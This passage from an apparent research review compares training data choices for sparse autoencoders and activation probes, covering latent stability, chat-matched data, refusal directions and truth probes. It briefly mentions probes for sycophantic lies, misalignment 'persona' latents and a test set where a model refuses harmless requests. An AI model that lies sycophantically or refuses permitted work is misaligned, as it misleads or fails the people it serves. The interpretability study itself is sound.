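The middle term is the penalty for a small dictionary, and the last term is the penalty for too little data. At 32,000 latents (where R* is about 17), replaying 40 million activations instead of using 640 million fresh ones lowers explained variance by 0.004, which is just inside the tolerance. Replaying 5 million lowers it by 0.032.

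The law predicts well within the range of the grid. When Koriagin and colleagues fitted it to only the smallest and largest budgets, it predicted the middle one with a typical error of 0.003. But its typical error over the whole grid, 0.0048, is about as large as the tolerance that defines the plateau. In six of the twelve combinations of width and budget, the law placed the start of the plateau one step too high. That would waste some disk space without harming the SAE, but there is no guarantee that errors elsewhere will also be too high. Since mathematical text needed twice the buffer of web text, a researcher with a new source should run a small pilot instead of relying on these coefficients.

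A higher N_eff also doesn't make a rare concept any less likely to be missing from the buffer, since that depends only on U.

### Scores that level off early

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million, 25 million, 50 million or 500 million activations. To get these amounts, they streamed FineWeb through three models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of each batch of new activations. They used four SAE designs and evaluated each SAE on SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

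One of these tests replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remains. A score of 0 is equivalent to replacing the activations with zeros, and 1 to leaving them unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, the 500-million SAEs scored an average of 0.007 higher than the 5-million ones and 0.002 higher than the 25-million ones.

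A gap of 0.007 on this scale may be larger than it looks, because setting activations to zero damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on the same kind of measure, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Automated interpretability scores behaved similarly, rising by 0.032 from 5 million to 500 million activations but by only 0.008 from 25 million to 500 million. More data had no consistent effect on several tests that intervene on a few latents to see whether only the intended property of the model's behaviour changes. It sometimes seemed to hurt. In one of the Qwen3-8B SAEs, the score for removing a spurious correlation fell from 0.273 at 5 million activations to slightly below zero at 500 million. The BatchTopK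 averages for Gemma rest on only four matched pairs of SAEs, so finding no difference there is weak evidence that none exists.

The clearest harm from more data was in feature absorption. Among the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, those trained on 500 million activations scored 0.098 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on 5 million, and the gap shrank steadily as the smaller budget rose. The effect is probably real, since Koriagin and colleagues saw absorption rise with buffer size in a different model and SAE design. A plausible explanation is that more data lets an SAE fit specific latents better, and these take over examples from general ones.

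### Random against farthest-point sampling

At each of the smaller budgets, Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which spreads the chosen activations across activation space and leaves few near-duplicates.

Farthest-point sampling favours long vectors because, at the same angle, longer vectors are farther apart. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.4 apart, while two of length 2 are 2.8 apart, so the longer pair counts as more diverse even though the directions differ by the same amount. In Gemma-2-2B, the excess length fell from 29% at 5 million activations to 19% at 50 million. In Qwen3-8B, it was 34% at 5 million.

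Random sampling did better on most of the intervention tests, as it had on reconstruction. For BatchTopK on Gemma with 5 million activations, it led by 0.023 in preserving next-token predictions and by 0.090 in removing spurious correlations. Farthest-point sampling usually did better on automated interpretability, but its average lead on Gemma was only 0.006 to 0.027.

Part of this trade-off may come from sparsity. The SAEs trained on farthest-point samples tended to have fewer active latents on ordinary text. In one Qwen3-8B comparison at 5 million activations, they averaged 63 active latents per token, compared with 86 for the SAEs trained on random samples, although both had the same sparsity target. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with fewer active latents were easier to explain by simple patterns of tokens. Having fewer active latents also makes reconstruction harder. Comparing the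 SAEs at equal sparsity would show how much of the difference remains.

This result supports the case for more data, since plain random sampling is hard to beat on fidelity to the model. It is only weak evidence against choosing data for concept coverage, because a sample balanced by subject might behave quite differently.

### Latents that keep changing

The strongest evidence for more data is about individual latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared each small-budget SAE with the 500-million one using the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs two sets one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as strictly matched if both runs paired it with the same partner at a cosine similarity above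 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Model and SAE design | Strictly matched at 5M | At 25M | At 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

The figures in every row were still rising at 50 million, although reconstruction had almost stopped improving by then. A looser test, which requires only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree on the partner, gives far higher figures. For Gemma with BatchTopK, they are 67% at 5 million and 83% at 50 million. But the pairings can agree on a partner that responds to something quite different. In one moderately aligned pair, the 5-million latent fired on medical words, particularly about cancer, and its partner in the 500-million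 SAE fired on mathematical expressions and code.

An SAE trained on 5 million activations can reconstruct the model's activations nearly as well as the reference SAE while using almost entirely different latents. A researcher who only needs good reconstructions can stop early, but one who wants to make claims about particular latents needs more data and can't rely on reconstruction scores to tell when there is enough.

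It is less clear that the data made the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that they used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 updates, while one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000. If they did make a single pass, the small-budget SAEs had far less training as well as less data.

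There is also no figure for how well two 500-million SAEs would match each other, so it is hard to say whether 28.9% is low. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both dictionaries (latents 2782 and 1507). That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same random weights. If they did, two independent teams should expect less agreement than the table shows.

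### How much reproducibility data could buy

Two studies of random starting weights help fill this gap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose applied the same strict test as Ghosh and colleagues to SAEs that differed only in the random seed for those weights. Besides the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, they found a 42% overlap on Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 32,000 latents trained on 8 billion tokens. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others.

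Longer training raised the overlap, and wider dictionaries lowered it. This is a problem for the volume view, because rare concepts need a wide dictionary, but latents in wider dictionaries are less likely to reappear under another seed. Paulo and Belrose also found that some unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well, but its closest counterpart under another seed pointed in a nearly unrelated direction.

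Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the same effect latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds, each on a billion GPT-2 activations from FineWeb. Each SAE had 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the test ignores the encoder. The model and the type of activation also differ.

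They then varied the amount of training from 10 million tokens to 10 billion. The unstable share fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%. The stable share kept rising, but by less and less. Going from 1 billion tokens to 10 billion, which is more than most researchers can afford, removed only about a fifth of the unstable latents.

A theorem from Ghosh and colleagues helps explain why. They prove that as the data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes, among other things, that training finds the best possible solution and that only one set of latents achieves that solution. More data can't guarantee either condition. Paulo and Belrose blame a failure of the first, since the SAE's loss has many local minima and different seeds end up in different ones.

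Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the second fails too. The unstable latents differ from seed to seed, but together they span roughly the same low-dimensional region of activation space each time. To see how this could happen, the researchers built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Many different sets of directions in the plane can rebuild the same activations about equally well, and the latents for those 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

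How much the instability matters depends on what the SAE is for. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents in GPT-2 hardly affected reconstruction, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the unstable ones firing less often. The descriptions of unstable latents also tended to be about spelling, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents. A study of which subjects a model represents may therefore lose little by ignoring unstable latents. Ignoring them is riskier in a study of rare concepts, because unstable latents fire less often on average and might include the latent for a rare concept.

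Changing the SAE design reduced instability much more than adding tokens did. At about 60 active latents per token, 0.3% of latents were unstable with the older ReLU design, 3.4% with JumpReLU and 9.8% with TopK. The ReLU design explained less variance than TopK (0.833 against 0.892), but JumpReLU explained nearly as much (0.884).

Combining SAEs trained with different seeds also helped. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary had far fewer unstable latents than one from a single run and explained nearly as much variance, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough. Spare compute might therefore be better spent on training several SAEs on a moderate amount of data than on training one on a very large amount. Koriagin and colleagues' stored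 buffers would keep the extra compute low, because all the SAEs could share the same activations.

But nobody has yet checked whether replayed data gives reproducible latents. Koriagin and colleagues held training fixed and varied the number of unique activations, but did not compare latents between runs. The seed studies compared latents, but lengthened training and added tokens at the same time. To separate the two effects, one could train one set of SAEs on 40 million activations shown 16 times and another on 640 million shown once, with several seeds for each, and count the strict matches within each set. If the counts were equal, the reproducibility credited to more data would be due to longer training, and the main argument for very large samples from a single source would be much weaker.

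## The case for matching the data to the use

A sample of any size can lack the situation a researcher wants to study. Web text contains plenty of writing about bombs and people asking for help, but it seldom shows a user asking an assistant how to build a bomb, a request that a chat model must either answer or refuse. On the third view, neither breadth nor volume makes up for this gap, so the researcher should choose the behaviour first and then collect text in which the model shows it.

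### Two datasets for one chat model

The most direct test is the experiment on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat mentioned earlier. In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the middle of this model, one using text from the Pile and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chat models. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, the ReLU design and the same settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens.

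A chat model takes input in a fixed format, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The researchers put both datasets into this format, wrapping each Pile passage as if it were a user's instruction. The Pile SAE was therefore trained on these tokens too, so a lack of them can't explain its results.

They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

| Trained on | Tested on | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Next-token prediction preserved |
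|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, explaining about 6 or 7 points more variance with fewer active latents. The gaps are moderate, and each row is based on only 20 passages.

The gap was much larger for refusal. Earlier work had found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The researchers computed this direction, r, as the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the last token before the reply in 64 pairs.

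To see how an SAE represents r, they replaced every activation with its reconstruction and took the same difference. The SAE's offset cancels, which leaves

r̂ = D [ z̄(harmful) − z̄(harmless) ]

where z̄ is the average firing of each latent. The bracket gives every latent a coefficient, which is large if the latent fires much more on one kind of instruction than on the other. The researchers took the k latents with the largest coefficients, refitted the coefficients to come as close to r as possible, and recorded the remaining error as a share of r's squared length. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to beat a single latent from the chat SAE.

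The top latents also differed in meaning. In the chat SAE, the first two fired on the turn markers after a harmful request, and the third fired on the same markers after a harmless one. The Pile SAE's top latent also fired on turn markers, but often at the end of the assistant's reply. Its second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile latent closest in direction to r seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words like "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers guess that harmful text is common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare, so a dictionary of this size has room only for the broader concept.

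Two further checks support the role of the data. An SAE trained on just 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the replies, also rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE. The researchers also trained a pair of SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chats rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for this task.

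These results come from one small model, with one SAE per dataset. A new random seed can replace many of an SAE's latents, so the exact count of 32 might change in a second run, though the whole gap is unlikely to disappear. The experiment also doesn't show whether a wider dictionary trained on the Pile would have captured refusal.

An SAE trained on general data might still work on chat conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-4o's base model with ordinary pretraining documents, then applied it to conversations with chat versions of the model. It found latents for misbehaving "personas" that activated more strongly after harmful fine-tuning. But that SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens, 64 times the width and 340 times the data of the Qwen SAEs. Few researchers can afford that, so matching the data to the use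 may be most helpful as a substitute for scale.

### Other chat models, and medicine

Newer chat models show a similar effect, and a second one that was not tested in the Qwen experiment. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of preparing text, with 41 million tokens for each SAE. The first, which is the usual practice, joins Pile documents end to end and cuts the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens. The second does the same with conversations. The third runs the model on each conversation separately.

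GPT-4o rated latents from 1 to 5 by how clear a pattern their five strongest examples showed. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share of latents that scored 4 or 5 was 7.0% with Pile blocks, 10.2% with conversation blocks and 21.1% with separate conversations. Switching from the Pile to conversations added about 3 percentage points, and keeping the conversations separate added about 11 more.

The likely reason is that when a block joins two conversations, activations from the second carry traces of the first. Longer context doesn't explain the gain, because in a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, truncating the separate conversations to 2,048 tokens barely changed reconstruction.

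The source of the text mattered more on the special tokens. For one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reconstruction error on these tokens was about 13 times as large with Pile blocks as with conversation blocks. Separating the conversations then cut the error by a further 45%. In the older Qwen model, the refusal latents fired on this kind of token, so an SAE that reconstructs these tokens poorly will probably miss refusal too.

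Matching by subject also seems to help. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from two Gemma 2 models. They compared these with Gemma Scope, Google's public SAEs for the same models, trained on general text. At equal sparsity, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance.

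Some of that is the home advantage already visible in the Qwen table. O'Neill and colleagues ran a more informative test on what each SAE failed to reconstruct, fitting a linear map from the activation h to the SAE's error h − ĥ. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has probably left out directions it could have represented with more latents. The medical SAEs' errors were smaller and harder to predict this way, so general SAEs seem to leave out medical features because they have too few latents.

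The example latents they show support the same conclusion. The medical SAE had latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear. Gemma Scope's latents on similar text included ones for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". The descriptions of both sets predicted firing well, with F1 scores above 0.9, so the difference is in what the latents are about. However, these are selected examples, and not every latent in the medical SAE represents a medical concept. One seems to respond to the letters "lapse" in "prolapse", whether the text is about a heart valve or a uterus.

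The dataset is also narrower than medicine as a whole. About 94% of its examples come from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform format. An SAE trained on it is suited to medical exam questions and might do much worse on a doctor's notes.

### Ways to specialise

Training a new SAE on domain text alone is the simplest way to specialise, but it discards whatever a general SAE has already learned. One alternative is to fine-tune a general SAE on the domain. Another is to leave the general SAE unchanged and train a small second one on its errors. If G(h) is the general SAE's reconstruction, the second SAE S learns

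S(h) ≈ h − G(h)

and the two outputs are added together. The general SAE handles grammar and common words, which leaves the second one free for what is peculiar to the domain.

An informal experiment in 2024 compared these three methods on Gemma 2B, using school and college textbooks in several subjects. Each subject had only 1 to 10 million tokens. The general SAE had 16 latents for every number in an activation, and the direct and residual SAEs each had two.

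The best method depended on the measure. The direct and fine-tuned SAEs preserved the model's predictions on the textbooks slightly better than the residual SAE did. But the fine-tuned SAE's latents were nearly the same as before fine-tuning. They fired about as often on web text, and their strongest examples were so similar that they would have received the same names. Fine-tuning made many existing latents slightly more suited to physics but didn't produce latents for physics.

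The residual SAE found much rarer latents. One, from college mathematics, fired on associativity (the rule that the grouping of terms doesn't matter) and never fired on the sample of web text. Two people rated 100 random latents from each SAE, direct and residual, for how specific they were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE a latent came from. The residual SAE scored higher, as it did in biology. The residual SAE is the method to try first for finding new concepts, although the evidence comes from one model and two raters.

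A fourth method is to keep the general text but oversample the domain. Suppose the domain makes up a share q of ordinary text and the researcher raises it to s. A concept that occurs only in the domain becomes s/q times as common, and one that occurs only elsewhere becomes (1 − s)/(1 − q) times as common. If biology makes up 0.1% of the text and the researcher raises it to 10%, concepts that occur only in biology become 100 times as common, while concepts that occur only elsewhere become 10% rarer.

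By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, a dictionary with a million alive latents would then cover biological concepts as rare as once in 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Outside biology, the rarest concepts it covers would change only from once in a million tokens to once in about 900,000. The gain in biology would far outweigh the loss elsewhere if the rule holds for other models and the model has learned the concepts. Anthropic researchers tried oversampling in 2024 with synthetic text about biological weapons. They reported that the SAE learned more latents on the subject and that classifiers built on those latents improved.

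### Finding the text, and weighting it

All these methods need domain text, and a researcher may have only a few pages of it to use as a seed. Muhamed and colleagues, whose physics experiment appears above, compared keyword search with dense retrieval, which turns each passage into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the seed's. SAEs fine-tuned on the text found by dense retrieval did better, especially on physics questions written in a different format from the seed. Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the questions, probably because the SAE was fitting the format of the papers.

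They also replaced the usual average over examples with a tilted loss:

L_t = (1/t) log [ (1/n) Σ exp(t · Lᵢ) ]

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is close to 0, this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. With four examples whose losses are 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, while the tilted loss at t = 1 is 3.67. The badly reconstructed example now has 95% of the weight in each update, compared with 25% before.

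A tilted loss gives extra weight to text that an SAE reconstructs badly, so it pushes the SAE to learn rare concepts if those are the ones it reconstructs badly. In the physics experiment, larger values of t did shift the latents towards rarer words. Descriptions of the latents also predicted their firing more accurately than with the ordinary loss. However, the latents fire more broadly, which makes them better for detecting a concept than for isolating it. A tilted loss would presumably also give extra weight to garbled text, since that is hard to reconstruct too.

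The paper's best-known result, a gain of 12.5 percentage points in worst-group accuracy, came from fine-tuning an SAE on retrieved data with the ordinary loss. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed the latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on a balanced set. Accuracy on the worst of the four profession-gender groups was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with one fine-tuned on 8 million retrieved tokens.

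Retraining the classifier after removing the latents nearly eliminated the specialised SAE's advantage, with the two SAEs scoring 89.0% and 89.5%. Cutting the general SAE from 32,768 latents to 4,096 beforehand made the advantage much larger. Even after retraining, the general SAE then reached only 57.1%, against 88.5% for the specialised one. Specialising seems to matter most when the dictionary is too small for the task.

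### Do base-model SAEs transfer to chat models?

If chat training mostly reuses what the base model already represents, a general SAE trained on the base model might work for both the base and chat models. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this in *Feature Drift*. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each, using 2 billion tokens of general text.

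Switching the test from general text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. As in the Qwen experiment, the text made more difference than the model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models and chat data did about 9% better than the transferred ones, with only a quarter as many tokens. The exception was the Qwen2.5 models, which showed hardly any loss. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in the base models' training data.

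A loss of 7 to 9% is small enough to make a separate chat SAE look unnecessary for many purposes. The loss isn't small simply because the two models have nearly identical activations. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13 to 17% of tokens where the activations differed most. On these tokens, the base SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activation with an error of only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5. The researchers conclude that chat training mainly changes when existing features fire.

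Refusal was again the hard case. On Gemma-2-2B, they tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from the base SAE's latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in that model. The cosine similarity was 0.30 with eight latents and 0.51 with 64. The unexplained share of the direction's squared length is 1 − cos², so even 64 latents missed about 74% of it. An SAE can therefore transfer well as measured by explained variance and still represent the behaviour under study badly. Galichin and colleagues did not repeat this test with their chat SAEs, so it isn't clear how much matched data would reduce that 74%.

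### Text written by the model itself

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains replies from many models, so even a chat dataset may not match what the model under study would write. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) used an extreme form of matching, in which each model wrote its own training text. They gave each model only the start-of-text token and let it continue, collecting roughly 100 million tokens for most models. They worried that text unlike anything the model has learned would produce latents that reflect the dataset instead of the model.

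The results were mixed. In SAEs trained on Pythia-2.8B, a base model, 29% of latents matched between two random seeds when the dataset was the model's own text. The share was 13 to 22% for three sets of instructions, a kind of text that base models rarely see. It was 23% for text generated by the smaller Pythia-1.4B, so the model's own text did better even than text from a closely related model.

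The advantage disappeared against ordinary web text. On Llama 3.2 3B, the share was 18% for the model's own text and 22% for both the Pile and FineWeb, and the own-text SAEs were also slightly less stable on most of the other models. Own-text SAEs did better in 12 of 18 classification tests, however, and in five of seven models they had fewer latents that fired often on random strings of tokens. Cho and colleagues suspect that the generated text lacked variety, which would mean that even perfectly matched text needs to be varied. For example, the first tokens of Gemma 2B's generated texts covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary.

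Cho and colleagues did not test chat models. Self-generated text has an obvious use there, because real user prompts can supply the variety. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took this approach for the Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. They first trained SAEs on general text, then fine-tuned them on conversations in which the prompts came from public datasets and the Gemma models wrote the replies. Starting from the general SAE speeds up training and lets researchers compare latents between the base and chat versions. However, the textbook experiment suggests that fine-tuned latents may stay so close to the originals that few new concepts appear. Most of the evaluations in *Gemma Scope 2* use general text, so they don't establish how much the chat stage helped.

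### A rival to coverage, or a kind of it?

Judging by the oversampling formula, matching is mostly coverage of a chosen region. At s = q the SAE is general. As s rises, the domain's rare concepts become common enough for the SAE to learn latents for them, and at s = 1 concepts found only outside the domain disappear. The two views differ mainly in what counts as a concept. For example, the Pile includes bombs, requests and apologies, so it would pass a check against a list of subjects needed to study refusal, but it has few cases of a user making a harmful request to an assistant. Coverage has to include situations as well as subjects, and *Breaking the Block* suggests that it also has to include the way the text is fed to the model.

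Matching has drawbacks that broader coverage avoids. The researcher has to know the use in advance, so a matched dataset is a poor way to discover behaviour that nobody expected. An SAE trained on matched data also performs worse on other data, as the chat SAE did on the Pile. Concepts can also still be rare within the matched data. Most users of chat models ask for harmless things, so someone studying refusal may need to oversample harmful requests even in a chat dataset.

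Mixing the two kinds of text is a reasonable compromise. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) trained crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models at once, on both FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M. But none of these experiments compares a matched dataset with a broad one of the same size that also includes the situation under study. If a dictionary trained on such a mixture reconstructed the refusal direction as well as one trained only on chats, there would be little reason to use only chats.

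## Do probes gain more from new kinds of text or from more examples?

Probes provide the clearest test of this dispute because their training data is easy to count. Each labelled example belongs to a kind, which is a group of examples that share a task, topic or format. With K kinds and n examples of each, the total is N = K × n, and an experimenter can change K and n separately.

Suppose a dataset has 10 kinds of text with 100 examples each. Adding 10 more kinds with 100 examples each doubles the total from 1,000 to 2,000, so if the probe improves, either the new kinds or the extra examples could be responsible. A fixed-total design removes this ambiguity by using 20 kinds with 50 examples each. To isolate the effect of size, the experimenter keeps the original 10 kinds and changes only the number of examples per kind. Much of the early evidence that variety helps comes from designs that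 add kinds and examples together.

### Adding opposite statements

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark fitted truth probes to one small dataset, then to that dataset plus its opposite. They did this with statements about cities and their negations, and with "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In both cases, adding the opposite statements raised the probes' average accuracy on datasets outside the training data.

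The difference-of-means probe shows why this can work. Let t be the model's direction for truth and c its direction for a close association between two things, such as Paris and France. In plain statements, the true ones have the association and the false ones lack it, so subtracting the class averages gives roughly t + c. In negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the false ones have the association, which gives t − c. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the probe's direction is

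½ [ (t + c) + (t − c) ] = t

and the association cancels. Ten times as many plain statements would only give a more precise estimate of t + c.

Most of the gain from negated cities was on negated Spanish translations, so the probe may mainly have learned to handle the word "not". The number statements are better evidence of cancelling because they contain no negation and look very different from the test statements. But adding the opposite dataset also doubled the number of examples, from 1,980 to 3,960 (counted before the researchers set aside a fifth for testing).

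More accurate probes did not always find directions with a stronger effect on the model. Marks and Tegmark also shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each direction to make the model treat false statements about Spanish translations as true. A score of 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as in true ones. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the difference-of-means direction's score from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26.

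The benefit of a second kind of text also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted to plain statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked plain statements almost perfectly but ranked negated ones backwards (AUROC near 0). Probes fitted to the same data in the middle layers worked on both.

### From one dataset to 41

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested variety on a larger scale. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers and grouped them into 17 tasks. Using LLaMA-2-7B-chat, they trained probes on 41 of these datasets, from 14 tasks, and tested them on the other eight, from the remaining three tasks: short-answer questions, summarisation and sentence completion.

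A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a dataset used for many earlier truth probes, was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but 54% accurate on the eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The probes trained on all 41 datasets reached about 70% on those eight, none of which were in their training data. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct scored 65%, only about 5 points below the probes.

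Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose when they went from one training task to 14, but the number of examples rose too. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept all 41 datasets and cut each from 800 examples to 10, reducing the total from as many as 32,800 examples to 410.

Together, the experiments suggest that little of the gain from adding tasks came from the extra examples. The figure of 10 leaves out the 100 labelled validation examples per dataset that Liu and colleagues used to choose which parts of the model to probe.

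Including the test datasets in the training mixture raised the logistic regression probe's accuracy from 69% to 79%. So even 41 datasets did not fully replace examples of the text the probe would be used on.

### What more of the same kind adds

Before these experiments, research on probing data concentrated on size. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, asked how many examples a researcher needs to tell whether one probing set-up is better than another. They started from a learning-theory bound, in which the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For logistic regression on vectors of 768 numbers, their recommendation works out at

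n ≈ 384 / d²

where d is the difference in accuracy that the researcher saw in a pilot study. A difference of 0.10 calls for 38,400 training examples, and a difference of 0.05 calls for four times as many.

This formula is only a rule of thumb. The bound requires the number of possible probes, which Zhu and colleagues calculate by multiplying the 2³² values a weight can take by the 769 weights. They should have raised 2³² to the power 769. In their experiments, the recommended sizes were still large enough, and often far larger than necessary. The formula also assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source, so researchers cannot use it to decide how many sources to include.

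In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using 1 to 10 spam emails. They paired these with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750. For the five best probes, the extra ordinary emails raised AUROC on held-out emails by an average of 0.045.

On spam text messages, which come from a different source, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam the probes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031. With 50 to 150 spam examples, the extra ordinary emails no longer improved AUROC, even on emails.

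They also had a language model write additional spam. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using 10 or 20 times as many examples gave worse results than doubling, perhaps because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

### When the test is a new kind

Probes trained on varied text can still do poorly on a kind of text missing from their training data. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets that covered general questions, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. On every dataset, probes trained on the other six did much worse than probes trained on that dataset.

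They then tried to build a probe for each dataset as a weighted sum of the probes for the other six. They chose the weights using labelled data from the target dataset, but the combined probe still did worse than an ordinary probe trained on that dataset, so reweighting the other probes was not enough. A single probe trained on all seven datasets, however, did almost as well as the seven separate probes.

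This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, partly because the two groups use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare their diverse probe with chance and with a probe trained on a single dataset, so 70% looks good. Azizian and colleagues compare theirs with a probe trained on the target, and Liu and colleagues' logistic regression probe also falls 10 points short of that standard. The tasks also differ, since Liu and colleagues mostly supplied the answers, while Azizian and colleagues had the model write them.

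Other papers report similarly mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but a probe trained on sycophantic lies did not work on those five. A single probe trained on all the types did well on every one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for intent on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th. The best design had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the held-out dataset, compared with 0.998 when the test data came from the training sources.

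Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, reached a similar conclusion about probes that detect attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. The probes needed both varied training data and a suitable design to work well across many sources. Kirch and colleagues (2026) also concluded that probes may need much more varied data to work in a new domain.

### Half-gain size

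If variety is valuable, a researcher still has to decide how many examples of each kind to collect. The most detailed measurements come from Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The study covers three concepts:

- "High-stakes" means that a lot depends on how the situation turns out. The concept and its test sets come from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).
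- "Harmful" means that the assistant's reply could hurt a person.
- "Instruction" means that the reply does what the user asked.

Each of the 14 test sets is a different kind of text. The four for the high-stakes concept are chatbot conversations, clinical documents, doctor–patient dialogues and records of an AI agent calling software tools. The harmful concept also has four sets, and the instruction concept has six. Each instruction set covers a different way a model can fail, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document that the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

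Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty fitted linear probes to activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 10 to 590 conversations and normally eight random samples at each size. When the writing models had a description of the kinds of text in the test data, cutting the training data from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes and 0.055 for harmful. The same cut lowered AUROC for instruction by 0.076 to 0.208, depending on which model wrote the data.

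To compare the speed of learning, Checkervarty fitted each set of results with the curve

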